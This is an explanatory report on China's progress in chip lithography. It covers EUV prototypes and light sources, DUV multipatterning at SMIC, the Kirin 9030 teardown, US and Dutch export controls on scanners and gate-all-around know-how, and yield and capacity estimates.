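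China's EUV prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors and other optical parts like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. China has a similar problem with older technology. A leading Chinese DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, which cites the Financial Times.

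Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions. But Huawei, which Reuters says coordinates much of the work, has since commented publicly. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Later that month, ANI still said the Shenzhen machine had produced no working chip.

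### Fifteen watts

Smaller Chinese companies are publicly developing only the light source. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup founded two years earlier by alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype that uses a laser and metal droplets, as ASML's source does. The company says the source produces more than 15 W of EUV light, can run for over 100 hours and has 90% domestic components. The company's investors include SMIC's investment arm, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Visitors did not see the source switched on, and the company hasn't said whether the 90% refers to the number of parts, their value or something else.

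For comparison, ASML introduced 250 W sources in 2018–2019, and its latest machines have sources of more than 600 W. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* covers most of the history.

| Year | Source | EUV power | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ASML's early demonstration machines | About 10 W | Intermediate focus |
| 2012 | Cymer, in ASML's NXE:3100 | Up to 11 W | During wafer exposure |
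| 2013 | Cymer | About 40 W | Intermediate focus |
| 2018–2019 | ASML, commercial production | 250 W | Intermediate focus |
| 2026 | Langdao Silex | Over 15 W | Not disclosed, probably at the plasma |

Where the power is measured, shown in the last column, makes a large difference. Plasma radiates in all directions, and the collector catches only part of the light. The collector absorbs some of what it catches, and the gas in the chamber absorbs a little more. If a collector caught 80% of the light counted at the plasma and reflected half of that, Langdao's 15 W at the plasma would become 6 W at the intermediate focus. ASML's 2018 source would then have about 40 times Langdao's power instead of 17 times, and a 600 W source would have 100 times.

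Langdao's other figures suggest that it measured EUV power at the plasma. The company says that its laser has a power of 1,000 W and that more than 2% of this becomes EUV light. At 2%, the plasma would emit 20 W. A collector would have to deliver three-quarters of that to give 15 W at the intermediate focus, which is implausible unless the true efficiency is well above 2%. The company also hasn't shown a complete collection system.

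*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao expects to need three to five years to reach mass production. Tom's Hardware expects the source to be suitable only for development tools in that time, since ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 11 W to 125–150 W. A newcomer might be faster now that others have shown what works. Langdao also says it has demonstrated the principle of a more powerful source, but hasn't published the power.

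Engineers can still use a weak source to test resists, look for defects in masks and develop mirrors, all of which China needs for a complete machine. EUVIC Optics, another Chinese startup, plans similar uses for its own prototype. In November 2026 it raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singaporean fund Vertex Ventures, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). EUVIC wants to use solid-state lasers instead of the industry's usual carbon dioxide lasers, collector mirrors made of many small segments, and wider tin nozzles that should clog less often. These changes may make the source easier to build, but the company has yet to show that they work at high power, and $7 million is far less than ASML spent.

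### How long China might need

Ahn thinks that China could demonstrate a homemade EUV machine once, but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within a decade. Such a machine would need suitable masks, pellicles and resists, and its builders would have to learn to control particles and hydrogen inside it. Ahn told The Korea Herald that this control takes decades of accumulated know-how. Ahn also suspects that China publicises prototypes for a political reason, to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

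ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). Fouquet has an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders, but he conceded that losing access to ASML's tools makes Chinese companies much more motivated to replace them.

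Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, is less dismissive. He told Reuters that there was "no doubt" the project was technically feasible, because China can copy a technology that already exists, and that only the timing was uncertain. ASML needed 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. The 2030 estimate would give the Shenzhen team about five years to get from a prototype to working chips, which is an easier goal than commercial production.

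Commercial competitiveness, the test the sceptics mostly apply to a Chinese machine, may be too strict, because a government that wants AI chips for strategic reasons could accept a slow and expensive machine. Suppose a Chinese machine exposed only 10 wafers an hour and worked half the time. It would make 43,800 exposures a year, enough for 2,190 finished wafers if each needed 20 EUV layers. Huawei's newest AI dies measure about 400 mm², and by the earlier yield formula each wafer would give about 118 good dies at a defect density of 0.1 per cm², or 24 at 0.5. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Matching that would take about six such machines at the higher yield and about thirty at the lower one.

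Even by this lenient test, China would need more than one prototype. It would need several reliable machines, each with its own set of precision mirrors, the parts the Shenzhen team has had the most trouble replacing.

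## Immersion lithography and multipatterning

SMIC has sold 7 nm-class chips since 2022 without an EUV machine. It prints them with immersion scanners, which use 193 nm deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. By the resolution formula, one exposure can't print lines closer than 71 nm from centre to centre. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives the resolution (half-pitch) of ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners as 38 nm, so the practical limit is about 76 nm. Yet SMIC's newest chips have wires with a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC makes them by building a single layer in several rounds, a technique called multipatterning.

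### How an old scanner prints finer lines

In multipatterning, a factory has to make the first pattern permanent before it prints the second, because resist adds up all the light it receives. Suppose the factory prints stripes of light 80 nm apart, shifts the mask by 40 nm and exposes the same resist again. The new bright stripes fall on the old dark gaps, so the resist receives an even dose of light and the pattern is lost.

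The most direct multipatterning method is litho-etch-litho-etch, in which the factory etches the first set of lines before printing the second. It prints lines 80 nm apart and etches them into a hard mask, a tough film beneath the resist. It then applies fresh resist, prints a second set of lines in the gaps and etches again. The hard mask now has a line every 40 nm, and a last etch copies this pattern into the layer below. A third round of printing and etching would reduce the pitch to about 27 nm.

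This method depends on overlay, because the scanner must put the second set of lines exactly halfway between the lines of the first. If the lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide and the second set lands 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. Wires that end up too close together can short-circuit.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure:

1. The scanner prints lines called mandrels, at a pitch it can manage.
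2. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film, including the mandrels' sides.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down and clears the film from the flat surfaces. A thin wall, or spacer, remains on each side of each mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers, two for every line that the scanner printed.

The same mandrel sets the position of both spacers, so no second exposure has to be aligned with the first. Their width depends on the thickness of the film, not on the wavelength of light.

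For quadruple patterning, the factory treats the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes an example from the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that the research firm SemiAnalysis cut open. SMIC appears to have printed mandrels 128 nm apart, which is easy for an immersion scanner. The first spacers were 64 nm apart, and the second spacers, 32 nm apart, became the fins of the chip's transistors.

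In a hypothetical example, each mandrel is 40 nm wide, the first spacers are 24 nm wide and the second spacers are 8 nm wide. The first spacers sit against the mandrel's edges, so their centres are 40 + 24 = 64 nm apart. The second spacers sit against the edges of the first, so their centres are 24 + 8 = 32 nm apart. If each mandrel is 2 nm too wide, the distances between the centres of neighbouring fins become 32, 34, 32 and 30 nm, an error that engineers call pitch walking.

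The mandrels are removed during production, so Ahmad and Wagner had to infer the 128 nm mandrel pitch from the fins. The fins in the processor cores alone would also have fitted an unusual scheme with two mandrel pitches, 120 and 110 nm. But the memory on the same chip has a more complicated fin pattern, and a single 128 nm pitch explains both.

Spacers produce only regular grids of unbroken lines. Circuits need gaps, so the factory uses further masks to cut the lines, and each cut has to land in the right place. Overlay therefore still matters, though less than in litho-etch-litho-etch.

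| Method | Pitch, starting from 80 nm | Exposures | What mainly sets the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | The mask |
| Litho-etch, twice | 40 nm | 2 | Overlay |
| Litho-etch, three times | 27 nm | 3 | Overlay |
| Self-aligned double | 40 nm | 1, plus cuts | Mandrel width and film thickness |
| Self-aligned quadruple | 20 nm | 1, plus cuts | Mandrel width and two film thicknesses |

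### What the extra steps cost

Every extra exposure needs its own mask and another round of coating, etching and cleaning. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, and says that a factory without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them. It estimates that Chinese factories use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. That looks high, because doubling 12 of 80 steps adds only 12 exposures (15%), and quadrupling them adds 36 (45%). The estimate is more plausible if it covers only the layers that need an immersion scanner, since cheaper machines can print the coarser layers.

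More steps also mean more chances to ruin a die. Suppose each extra exposure adds five process steps, and each step ruins 0.1% of the remaining dies. Then 36 extra exposures would ruin about 16% of the dies that would otherwise have worked, even with perfect alignment.

Spacer methods need fewer exposures but more deposition and etching. A factory with plenty of deposition and etching tools can therefore use fewer scanner hours, but without those tools it can't make much use of its scanners at the finest pitches.

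### Where the rules draw the line

The American rule of October 2023 has two tests for scanners that use light of 193 nm or longer. The first is resolution, which BIS calculates using the formula from the previous section, with k1 at its minimum of 0.25. BIS controls machines that reach 45 nm or less, which for 193 nm light requires a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. A machine without water can't exceed 1, so the test mainly separates immersion scanners from older dry ones.

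The second test is "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern to one that it printed itself. A smaller number means more accurate alignment. The rule has one band for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less and another for those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

The Dutch had already restricted exports of ASML's better machines. Their regulation dates to 30 June 2023 (van Gerven, *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*), took effect on 1 September and covers the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It doesn't mention China. Its full title, given by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), refers to equipment missing from the EU's common control list, so this was a national measure. Exporters apply to the Dutch Central Import and Export Office, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for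 advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

That left the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which fall into the 1.50–2.4 nm band. BIS covered them through the de minimis rule. From 17 November 2023, any controlled American content brought such a machine under US law if the buyer would use it for advanced-node chips. BIS exempted machines exported from a country that had them on its own control list.

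The Dutch government used that exception in September 2024 by adding the two models to its list, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to ship them (ASML, 2024). The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) cites security, because the machines can help produce chips that play a key role in advanced military applications. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*.

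| In force | Government | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i, if for advanced-node chips |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and 1980i, with a Dutch licence in place of the American one |
| December 2024 | United States | Upgrades, software and measuring tools for DUV scanners |

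BIS's December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) deals with what a factory does to a scanner after buying it. The rule covers any hardware, software or know-how designed to raise a controlled scanner's hourly output by more than 1%. It also covers chip-design software made for multipatterning and "computational lithography" software for DUV masks, which predicts how a mask will print, corrects its shapes and helps split one layer among several masks. Earlier rules controlled computational lithography software only for EUV. BIS also added tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, because good alignment lets older scanners make advanced chips.

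These additions are only partly restricted. BIS put them on a new list of items that also have legitimate uses in ordinary chip factories and, in its view, don't justify a countrywide licence requirement, and it moved the 1.50–2.4 nm scanners to the same list. Exporters need a licence for items on this list mainly when the buyer makes advanced chips or is one of certain firms on the Entity List. The American Enterprise Institute calls the December measures "meaningful speed bumps" and notes that China has its own capable software industry.

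### Why an overlay limit leaves a gap

Almost any modern immersion scanner meets the resolution criterion, so the control depends on overlay. There is no abrupt change in capability at the overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.4 nm. A machine just outside a limit has the same wavelength as one just inside it and can have the same lens, but it will waste a few more dies.

Scanner overlay is also only one source of misalignment. The wafer warps, the mask has small errors, and heat distorts both. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the other sources contribute 2.5 nm, the total error is 2.9 nm with a scanner overlay of 1.5 nm and 3.5 nm with an overlay of 2.4 nm. A factory with the worse scanner can still reach 2.9 nm by cutting the other errors to 1.7 nm, for example by measuring each wafer's shape and correcting for it. This is presumably why BIS restricted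 the measuring tools a year later.

Another problem is that the limit applies to a machine when ASML ships it. The American Enterprise Institute says that Chinese companies bought scanners legally and then upgraded them. An upgrade isn't always necessary, either. According to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, ASML recommends the 1980Di for "multiple patterning requirements" in its product brief, so SMIC used the machine for one of its advertised purposes.

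Self-aligned patterning further weakens the overlay limit, because the spacing within a grid of spacers doesn't depend on a second exposure. A scanner with mediocre overlay can print good mandrels, but it will have more trouble with the cuts and the vertical connections between layers.

The American Enterprise Institute wants regulators to control scanners by capability (wavelength, aperture, immersion and overlay) instead of by what the buyer declares. The American rule already uses all four, directly or through the resolution formula. Its weak points are the overlay cut-off and its reliance on end use to control less accurate machines. Controlling every immersion scanner, regardless of overlay, would fix both, but it would also restrict factories making 28 nm chips, which need the same machines. The institute's other proposal, a presumption of denial for all of China, would have nearly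 the same effect.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

TSMC made Huawei's best phone chips until US controls stopped it in late 2020. Huawei returned in 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on a 7 nm-class process called N+2. The Kirin 9030 uses the next version, N+3, and is the best evidence so far of what a factory can do with immersion scanners alone.

Ahmad and Wagner compared it with the MediaTek Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones made on TSMC's N6. N6 also descends from a 7 nm process, but TSMC uses EUV on it, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the controls have held SMIC back. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

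| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Pitch of next metal layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat across the chip. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5% lead in density comes entirely from its shorter cells. The density figure is a weighted average for two common types of cell. It measures how tightly the process can pack logic, but a whole chip will contain fewer transistors per square millimetre.

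SMIC made the cells shorter partly by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6. It also used only two fins per transistor, as N6's compact cells do, which saves space but gives a weaker current. It reduced the pitch of the lowest wires to 32.5 nm, which required quadruple patterning, while TSMC needed only double patterning. These wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm as a result of the quadruple patterning, and their trenches narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above.

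SMIC's lowest wires have a 32.5 nm pitch, about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop chips, but this doesn't put SMIC ahead. These wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel can space them more widely because it delivers power from the back of the chip.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier, but its efficiency is worse. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Much of that gap comes from Apple's better designs and newer TSMC processes, so the lack of EUV machines doesn't explain all of it. Apple's older M1, from 2020, is a more informative comparison, and its main core is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

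The smallest cores are 45% more efficient at integer work than those in the previous Kirin, but the middle cores are 7% less efficient. Graphics tests ran 70–79% faster, partly because of two extra graphics units. The middle and small cores couldn't hold their rated top speeds, which suggests limits on heat, power or stability.

TechInsights had opened the same chip six months before SemiAnalysis published its results. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also classes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm process, and finds it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The two assessments sound different mainly because TechInsights compares N+3 with 5 nm and SemiAnalysis compares it with N6. By SemiAnalysis's figures, N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5. The two companies compete, and SemiAnalysis openly disparages TechInsights, so their agreement that N+3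 is a scaled 7 nm process is reassuring.

Ahmad and Wagner think that N+3 is more expensive and less mature than N6, which is very likely given the extra patterning. But neither teardown can show how many chips SMIC threw away, because chips that failed testing would not have reached the shops.

### How much further SMIC can go

SemiAnalysis also sketched two future processes. They are its own projections, and SMIC may do something else.

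In the first, N+4, the cell height falls to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm. This would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5, which Huawei was already using in 2020. The wiring would be the difficult part. The third metal layer (M2) now has a pitch of 40 nm, so SMIC can make it by double patterning from mandrels 80 nm apart. N+4 would need a pitch of about 35 nm, with mandrels 70 nm apart, which is below an immersion scanner's theoretical limit of 71 nm. SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning for that layer, and probably for the second layer (M1) too, unless it relaxed M1's pitch and accepted less flexible wiring.

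N+5 would reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front, so the lowest wires could even be spaced slightly further apart, at 34 nm. But SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers, align patterns on both sides and connect them. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+5 would be about as dense as the high-performance version of Intel's 18A process, but much more expensive to reach.

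After that, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic. Its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, but this figure counts every layer in the stack. Counted the same way, a 2026 AMD processor would have 460 million.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong. If SMIC does so, sanctions that name only SMIC would miss some of the factories using these processes.

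### What the yield estimates are worth

The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields "as low as 20 percent". The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%. These figures can't be combined into a range of 20–40% for SMIC's yield, because a yield is hard to interpret without the area of the die.

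The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, measures about 140 mm². By the simple yield formula, a 20% yield at that size implies 1.15 defects per square centimetre, and a 400 mm² AI die on the same process would yield only 1%. If the 20% refers to the 400 mm² die instead, the defect density is 0.40 per square centimetre and the phone chip's yield is 57%. A factory with the higher defect density could hardly make AI chips, while one with the lower density could make them at a price a determined government would pay.

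The institute's figures also warrant caution because they come from a technology news site's report of March 2025, months before the Kirin 9030 appeared. They concern a "5 nm" process, but the teardowns place SMIC's best process in the 7 nm class, so it isn't clear which process the figures apply to. The two figures are also hard to reconcile if the cost is per working chip, because a process with a 20% yield should then cost several times as much as TSMC's, unless TSMC's yield is also very low. The 40–50% probably refers to the cost per wafer.

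The AI-chip figure is also ambiguous because TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in Huawei's accelerators of that period. A range of 20–40% fairly summarizes the reports, but it shouldn't be used in calculations as if it had been measured on a known die.

### From scanners to wafers

Export controls can't do much about machines that China already has. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners that year, so about 90 went to China, for $5–7 billion. China probably has around 340 immersion scanners in total.

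The institute estimates that the 90 machines alone could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. It assumes that each machine processes 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or 2.4 million passes. The whole calculation is

wafers per year = machines × passes per machine × utilisation ÷ passes per wafer

where utilisation is the share of that maximum which the factory achieves. A utilisation of 100% is impossible. Scanners stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, and factories also use them for test wafers and for redoing bad exposures. The number of immersion passes per wafer is uncertain too. The institute's 80 steps, multiplied by its 1.5 to 2, would give 120 to 160 passes, but the number could be nearer 50 if the coarser layers go through other machines. The table gives the output of 90 scanners in millions of wafers a year.

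| Immersion passes per wafer | 100% utilisation | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 160 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

"Several million" is therefore right only under generous assumptions. By the institute's own multiplier, the 90 machines would give less than two million even if they ran full-time. About one million is a more sensible estimate.

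At a defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 24 working AI dies of 400 mm², so Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would take about 67,000 wafers. Nine scanners could print them, even with 160 passes per wafer and 50% utilisation. Because machines specialise in certain layers and the best overlay requires sending a wafer back to the same machine, a real production line would need more than nine scanners, but far fewer than 340.

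A shortage of scanners is unlikely to be the main limit on Chinese AI chip production at present. Yield and the other machines on an advanced production line matter more. Most of China's immersion scanners are used for other chips, since 28 nm factories also depend on them, but the government could move some of that capacity to AI chips if it were willing to make fewer ordinary ones. A ban on new immersion scanners would limit China's expansion over many years, but it would come too late to prevent production on the scale Huawei has planned.

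### China's own immersion scanners

SMIC has also begun testing a Chinese-made immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips. It is trying the scanner with multipatterning for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The institute cites this as an example of a gap in the export rules, which is odd because no rule on the sale of finished scanners can stop a Chinese company from buying one in China. Only controls on parts and know-how could have slowed the scanner's development.

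The US Bureau of Industry and Security lists impairing China's development of its own chip-making ecosystem as one of the two main aims of its December 2024 measures. Optics may be the hardest part of a DUV machine for China to replace, since a leading Chinese model reportedly relies on lenses from Zeiss.

A test at SMIC doesn't mean that the scanner is ready for production. A 28 nm chip needs little multipatterning, so it tolerates much looser alignment than a 7 nm chip. A production scanner must also be fast and reliable. ASML's 1980i can process more than 6,000 wafers a day, and a fab using scanners with half that output would need twice as many of them, with twice the operators and cleanroom space. Still, China needs a domestic immersion scanner much less urgently than a domestic EUV machine, because it can keep using the ASML scanners it has for as long as it can maintain them.

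## Gate-all-around transistors

SMIC's best process builds its transistors as fins. Leading factories outside China have begun to replace fins with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), whose gate surrounds the channel on every side. The United States restricts exports of the design software and manufacturing know-how for these transistors. No Chinese factory is known to sell chips made with them, so the controls came before any known Chinese production.

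### Why short transistors leak

Current enters a transistor at the source, crosses a short stretch of silicon called the channel and leaves at the drain. The gate is an electrode beside the channel, with a thin insulator in between. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel stops nearly all the electrons in the source. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and current flows.

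The drain's voltage can also lower the barrier, even when the gate is off. In a long channel the drain is too far away to matter, but in a short one it is close enough to have this effect. The number of electrons with enough energy to cross rises exponentially as the barrier falls. At room temperature, every 60 mV of lowering multiplies the leakage by about ten. If a chip has 100 billion transistors and each leaks a billionth of an ampere at 0.7 V, the chip wastes 70 W while idle. If the drain lowers every barrier by another 60 mV, the chip wastes about 700 W.

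A textbook approximation gives the distance over which the drain's influence dies away:

reach = √(3 × t × d ÷ n)

where t is the thickness of the silicon, d is the thickness of a silicon dioxide insulator and n is the number of sides that the gate covers. The 3 is the ratio of the two materials' permittivities, which measure how they respond to an electric field. To keep leakage low, the gate has to be several times as long as the reach. With 6 nm of silicon and 1 nm of insulator, the reach is 4.2 nm for a gate on one side, 3.0 nm for gates on two opposite sides and 2.1 nm for a gate all the way round.

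A planar transistor has a gate only on top of thick silicon, so current can leak along a path too deep for the gate to control. A FinFET reduces this leakage by using a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. In most gate-all-around designs, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal strips of silicon, called nanosheets, and the gate wraps each one completely.

The improvement over a good FinFET is smaller than the formula suggests. A fin is tall and thin and a nanosheet is wide and thin, so the gate acts mainly through two broad faces in both, and n is not much above 2. But some current can leak under the gate where a fin's base joins the wafer, while a nanosheet has gate metal below it. Factories can also grow a film 5 nm thick more evenly than they can carve a fin 5 nm wide.

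BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) says gate-all-around designs operate 50% faster than "bulk technologies". That term probably means planar transistors, so the figure doesn't show how much a company that already makes FinFETs would gain.

### More channel in the same space

Nanosheets also carry more current for the space they occupy. The current through an open transistor is roughly proportional to its effective width, meaning the length of channel surface next to the gate when you look at the transistor end-on. For the two newer types it is

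one fin = 2 × height + width

stacked sheets = number of sheets × 2 × (width + thickness)

The table compares transistors in a strip of wafer 38 nm wide, which is enough for two 6 nm-wide fins at the 32 nm spacing of SMIC's newest process. The fins are assumed to be 50 nm high and the sheets 5 nm thick.

| Transistor | Calculation | Effective width |
|---|---|---|
| Planar | 38 | 38 nm |
| Two fins | 2 × (2 × 50 + 6) | 212 nm |
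| Three stacked sheets | 3 × 2 × (38 + 5) | 258 nm |
| Four stacked sheets | 4 × 2 × (38 + 5) | 344 nm |

Three sheets give 22% more width than two fins. A FinFET maker could match that width by making the fins about 62 nm tall, though taller fins are harder to etch straight.

The difference grows as cells get smaller. Transistors use a whole number of fins, so the next step down from two fins is one, which halves the effective width to 106 nm. Sheets can be made almost any width, and a stack of three 25 nm sheets still provides an effective width of 180 nm. SMIC's compact cells already use only two fins per transistor, so SMIC is close to the point where this difference matters.

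P-type transistors, one of the two kinds in a logic circuit, gain less from sheets than their effective width suggests. Positive charges carry the current in these transistors, and on standard wafers they move more slowly along the flat faces of a sheet than along the sides of a fin.

### How a factory makes the sheets

The trick is to build the stack as a solid block and then dissolve every other layer.

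1. **Growing the stack.** A deposition machine grows a layer of silicon-germanium on the wafer, then a layer of silicon, and repeats this until it has three or four pairs. The silicon will become the sheets, and the silicon-germanium keeps them apart for now.
2. **Cutting strips.** An etching machine cuts straight down through the stack and leaves strips as wide as the finished sheets. Engineers call this anisotropic etching.
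3. **Placing a dummy gate.** The factory lays a bar of polysilicon across each strip to reserve the gate's place, then etches away the strip on both sides of the bar.
4. **Adding inner spacers.** An isotropic etch, which works in all directions, eats a little way into the exposed ends of the silicon-germanium. Insulator fills the notches, so that the gate won't touch the source or drain.
5. **Growing the source and drain.** New crystal grows from the ends of the silicon sheets and anchors them.
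6. **Releasing the sheets.** The factory removes the dummy gate. Another isotropic etch reaches in from the sides and dissolves the remaining silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon sheets suspended between source and drain.
7. **Filling the gaps.** A deposition machine coats every face of every sheet with insulator, a layer of atoms at a time, and then fills the gaps with metal to form the gate.

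Step 6 needs an etch that removes silicon-germanium but leaves silicon nearly intact. To free a sheet 30 nm wide, the etch must travel 15 nm from each side. If it removes silicon-germanium 100 times as fast as silicon, the sheet's edges lose 0.15 nm from each of the top and bottom faces, or 6% of the thickness of a 5 nm sheet. At a ratio of 20 to 1, they lose 30%. The middle of the sheet is exposed only at the end and loses almost nothing, so the sheet ends up uneven in thickness.

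US controls apply at several of these points. The design software control (3D006) applies before step 1, when engineers design the circuit. The know-how control (3E905) covers the recipes for steps unique to gate-all-around chips, such as growing the stack and releasing the sheets. Two other entries cover etching machines, both the isotropic type used in steps 4 and 6 and the anisotropic type used in steps 2 and 3. BIS notes that manufacturers also use precise anisotropic etching to shape fins, and highly selective etching for multipatterning. The machine controls can therefore hurt SMIC's current FinFET production lines, while 3D006 and 3E905 affect only the next type of transistor.

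### The software control of 2022

3D006 began in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2021, about two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, all 42 members, including Russia, agreed to control four technologies, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls*. One was software for designing gate-all-around chips. The others were two materials for high-power electronics and a type of combustion for gas turbines.

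BIS published the US version in August 2022, and it took effect on 14 October, a week after the much broader chip rules. It defines a GAAFET as a device with one or more channels and a common gate that surrounds and controls all of them. Software falls under 3D006 if it is "specially designed" for developing chips with such transistors and also meets one of two conditions:

- it turns a description of how data moves through a circuit into the geometric file from which a foundry makes masks;
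- it optimises the rules for power or timing.

The phrase "specially designed" is hard to apply to chip-design software. BIS acknowledged that design programs differ by function rather than by the type of chip they are for, and that suppliers often sell them in modules. The same program can lay out FinFETs or GAAFETs, depending on which foundry's process design kit (a package of data about its transistors) the user loads. The control applies whether or not the software comes with a kit. BIS issued the control before it had a clear test for what it covered. It delayed the control for 60 days and asked the public which software features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits.

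### The know-how control of 2024

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 3E905, which covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In export law, "technology" means information, such as process instructions and specifications. The entry explicitly includes recipes, which BIS defines as the conditions and parameters for a particular process step. BIS justified the control by saying that these chips are more efficient and capable, which helps AI and military applications, and that it expects them to tolerate radiation better.

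The entry covers only know-how for a "wafer production facility". It doesn't cover a chip's layout file or the software that produces the file. It also excludes process design kits, unless they include libraries for certain chips on the control list. A foundry can therefore give its customers what they need to design a chip without revealing how it makes the transistors.

BIS also excluded vertical gate-all-around structures, such as those in 3D NAND. In this type of memory, the channel is an upright tube that passes through a stack of gates, each surrounding it. That fits the definition of a GAAFET, so without the exclusion, know-how for ordinary storage chips would have needed a licence. The wording covers vertical architectures in general and gives 3D NAND only as an example, so read literally, it would also exempt vertical transistors in future logic chips or DRAM.

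BIS had already restricted much of this know-how through its end-use rule for advanced-node factories and by putting SMIC on the Entity List. But the end-use rule doesn't cover a research institute with no factory, or a Chinese engineer working in Oregon. 3E905 covers both because it applies regardless of what the recipient plans to do.

### A licence for the whole world

Exporters need a licence to send 3E905 technology to any country, including close allies. Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, calls this an unusual control. The same requirement applies to EUV masks and to the two types of etching machine, which BIS had already listed in 2023. It also covers electron microscopes designed for imaging chips and software that reconstructs a chip's layout from their images, because both help with copying other companies' designs.

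BIS reviews license applications for China with a presumption of denial, and those for a group made up mostly of Wassenaar members with a presumption of approval. It reviews the rest case by case.

A licence exception called Implemented Export Controls removes the licence requirement for exports to countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item. BIS keeps a list of which countries qualify for which items. The exception gives allied governments a commercial reason to copy the American rule, because their companies can then receive the technology without a licence application. It also lets countries coordinate their controls without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked them. BIS said the new controls were consistent with those of several partners, and that the United States would still pursue their adoption by the multilateral regime.

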